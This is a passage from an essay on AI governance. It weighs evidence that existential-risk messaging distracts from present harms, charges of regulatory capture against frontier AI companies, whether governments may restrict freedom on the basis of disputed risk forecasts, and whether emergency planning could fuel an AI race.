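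The best evidence on this claim comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

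The headlines about existential threats raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

One contrary result came from the second study, in which people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, some of which would look true by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual standard of significance. In the third and largest study, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The published figures imply that the true effect in that study was probably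 between a 0.2-point fall and a 0.4-point rise, so a fall as large as the second study's looks unlikely.

This is fairly good evidence of what people worry about after reading a few headlines. It is much weaker evidence of the effect of years of news coverage, and it doesn't measure budgets or legislative time. A minister can worry equally about two problems and still have money for only one. People who make the distraction claim are usually thinking of ministers, research funders or newspaper editors.

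The evidence on whether planning for advanced AI crowds out legislatures' work on present harms is only anecdotal. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Newsom signed a California law on companion chatbots covering suicidal users and children. The EU's AI Act covers both discrimination in hiring and systemic risks from the largest models. These cases show that lawmakers can address present and future harms together, but nobody knows what else they would have done with the time. Crowding out is easier to see inside an agency with few qualified testers. Researchers could measure it by recording how agencies divided their staff before and after they began work on advanced AI.

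Campaigners who worry about future AI may also have less influence on public attention than their critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, conclude that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilization, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. If they are right, campaigners have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

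### Who benefits from the story?

Another complaint is that planning for superintelligence flatters the companies that want to build it. If a government holds crisis exercises about a product, investors may conclude that the product will be enormously powerful. Lazar replies that a conditional statement can't plausibly add to hype. That is true while the condition stays attached, but a headline writer may drop it. A government can reduce the problem by publishing a scenario in which AI disappoints alongside the dramatic ones. Britain's current set has no such scenario.

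The more serious accusation is regulatory capture, in which rules meant to benefit the public end up serving the industry. David Sacks, who advises President Trump, has made it repeatedly. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In September 2026 he suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off new calls for reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In December he again used the phrase "regulatory capture", this time about Amodei's plan.

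Certification rules can protect large AI companies from smaller competitors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Suppose certifying a model costs $5 million. That is 0.05% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half for one that takes in $10 million. The large company might gladly pay if the rule kept the small one out of the market.

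But a government can write rules that place the burden on large companies. SB 53, for example, exempts small startups from its heavier duties. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei told critics the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". The waiting period in Amodei's later plan fits that description, because a company that had to wait 75 days before using a much stronger model in its research would give its rivals that time to catch up.

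That doesn't prove the plan is selfless. A company that expects to fall behind might want a rule that slows the leader, and one that intends to be careful anyway would prefer that its competitors have to be careful too. If this is an attempt at regulatory capture, it isn't going well so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

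The critics have interests too. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that Sacks, a venture capitalist, made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Investors in startups stand to lose from rules that favour large firms. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Debatable* that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI are all spending on politics to influence AI rules. Since every side has interests, a proposal's source is a reason to read it closely but little more, and it is better to ask how the proposal would affect a small competitor.

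The same goes for Sacks's preference for disciplining AI companies through product liability instead of making them seek approval. Constantin (2026) observes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe has already chosen strict liability, under rules that start on December 9. Liability is harder for large companies to capture than an approval process, since a startup pays nothing until its product hurts someone. But like the compensation and insurance that Howell favours, it is least useful for the largest disasters.

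Chatham House, a British think tank, advises officials to label assumptions as such, ask whose interests they serve, and work out what would be lost under a policy if the assumption behind it proved false. For example, a government that relies on steady growth in AI performance should consider what it would lose if performance levelled off. This exercise is useful because sceptical assumptions also serve somebody's interests.

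| Assumption | Who may gain if officials accept it | Possible cost if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will arrive by 2030 | AI companies raising money | Spending on safeguards that nobody needs yet |
| AI progress will soon stall | Companies that would rather not be tested | No safeguards ready in time |
| Whoever builds AGI first will win | Companies seeking subsidies | A race that nobody had to run |
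| Only the largest developers are dangerous | Small developers | A dangerous model that nobody examines |

Chatham House also wants governments to assess some AI projects before anyone develops them, and to exclude any expected benefits that depend on a breakthrough that hasn't happened. A finance ministry could apply that rule to promises that AI will soon pay off the national debt.

### Can a government act on a disputed belief?

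A government may have no right to impose a rule, even if the rule benefits no company. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy: a government may not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that a reasonable person could reject. On their view, weak estimates of extinction risk are a political problem as well as a scientific one. Officials owe an explanation to the people they restrict, and a forecaster's estimate alone does little to justify a restriction.

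Tokson replies that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a huge number of existing laws and prevent most new ones. He has a point, since governments legislate on questions where reasonable people disagree, such as whether long prison sentences deter crime or whether a minimum wage reduces employment.

Political philosophers have a narrower version of the principle. John Rawls thought that citizens should justify basic political decisions to one another with reasons that others could accept, including uncontroversial conclusions of science. He mainly wanted to stop people from imposing a religion or a complete philosophy of life on those who don't share it. A forecast about AI is neither, but one that nobody can check may feel much the same to someone who has to obey a law based on it.

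Everyone else's freedom matters too. A company that trains a dangerous system exposes bystanders to a risk because it holds the disputed belief that the risk is small, which the bystanders could reasonably reject. So the principle doesn't obviously favour leaving companies alone, unless one adds, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom.

Their objection is best read as a matter of degree. They write that explanation matters most when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall much more on some people than on others, and they demand less of forecasts used for lower-stakes measures, such as preparing for economic disruption. By this standard, a ban on releasing open-weight models needs a very good justification. It would take something valuable from researchers and small companies who have done nothing wrong, and the government would have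 to tell them that a catastrophe was likely enough to justify their sacrifice. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million could reasonably reject that claim.

The government can require companies to report test results without claiming that disaster is likely. It only has to say that it doesn't know what the most capable systems can do and that the companies do. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% and someone who puts it at one in a million can both accept that. The duty applies to a few rich companies, which lose some staff time and a little privacy but can still build and sell what they like. A company could still raise ordinary complaints about regulation, such as that the form is badly designed or that officials might leak its secrets.

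Some measures, such as the power to block risky training runs in Amodei's plan, fall in between. That power would restrict only a few companies but could cost them billions of dollars. It would be harder to justify if officials acted on test results they could not publish, because the public would have to trust them that the danger was real. A government could partly address this by letting independent experts see the results and say publicly whether the results justified the decision.

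### Could planning start a race?

The last worry is that governments might help create the danger by preparing for it, because predictions can be self-fulfilling. Nordmann mentions Moore's law, the observation that chips improve at a steady exponential rate, which the computer industry adopted as a roadmap and worked to fulfil. If officials tell one another that AI will decide which country dominates the century, each government has a reason to build it first and to be less careful in building it.

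A precaution against a hypothetical weapon can end up producing that weapon, as happened with the atomic bomb. Fear that Germany would build one helped to start the American project. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, but the Americans carried on and tested theirs the following July. The decision to start the project may still have been right, because nobody could be sure about Germany at the time and a German bomb would have been a catastrophe.

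Researchers have found similar thinking in AI policy. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev) describes a 2022 study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. The study found that all four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and it warned of "lock-in", in which past investments and promises create pressure to deliver on them. Those documents, however, were national strategies for promoting AI. A country that publishes a plan to lead the world in AI is already competing, but an emergency plan for a system that has escaped control gives rivals little reason to hurry.

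Oldenburg and Papyshev also compare three manifestos and argue that fatalism about AI narrows the choices that policymakers consider. They analyse only one text from each camp, so the comparison is suggestive at most. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity by default, wants an international "off switch", while the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to bring abundance, wants to accelerate its development. Both believe that AI will be decisive, so that belief alone doesn't lead to a race. People also have to believe that whoever builds advanced AI first will be able to control it and keep the benefits.

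Even a small effect on the race could outweigh the benefits of a plan. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% and a plan would prevent 5% of the loss. Leaving aside its costs and other benefits, the plan does net harm if it raises the chance of disaster above about 10.5%, because 95% of 10.5% is roughly 10%. If the plan would prevent half of the loss, the chance would have to rise above 20%. Weak safeguards that come with a lot of alarming publicity are therefore the most likely to do net harm.

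Governments did not start the present competition, though. OpenAI set its own goal of building an automated researcher, and companies would keep pursuing such goals even if governments stopped planning. Plans could make things worse if they assume the competition will have a winner, such as a secret programme to reach AGI before China or a subsidy for whichever company is ahead. Testing bodies, repairs to hospital computers and shared procedures for reporting accidents carry much less of this risk, and a rival that copied them would make everyone safer.

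It is harder to tell whether crisis games do harm. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots game may learn which tests to run on an American company's claims, or they may come away wanting to match the $200 billion that China spends in the game's story. RAND could easily find out by asking players, before and after each game, how much they would spend on reaching AGI first.
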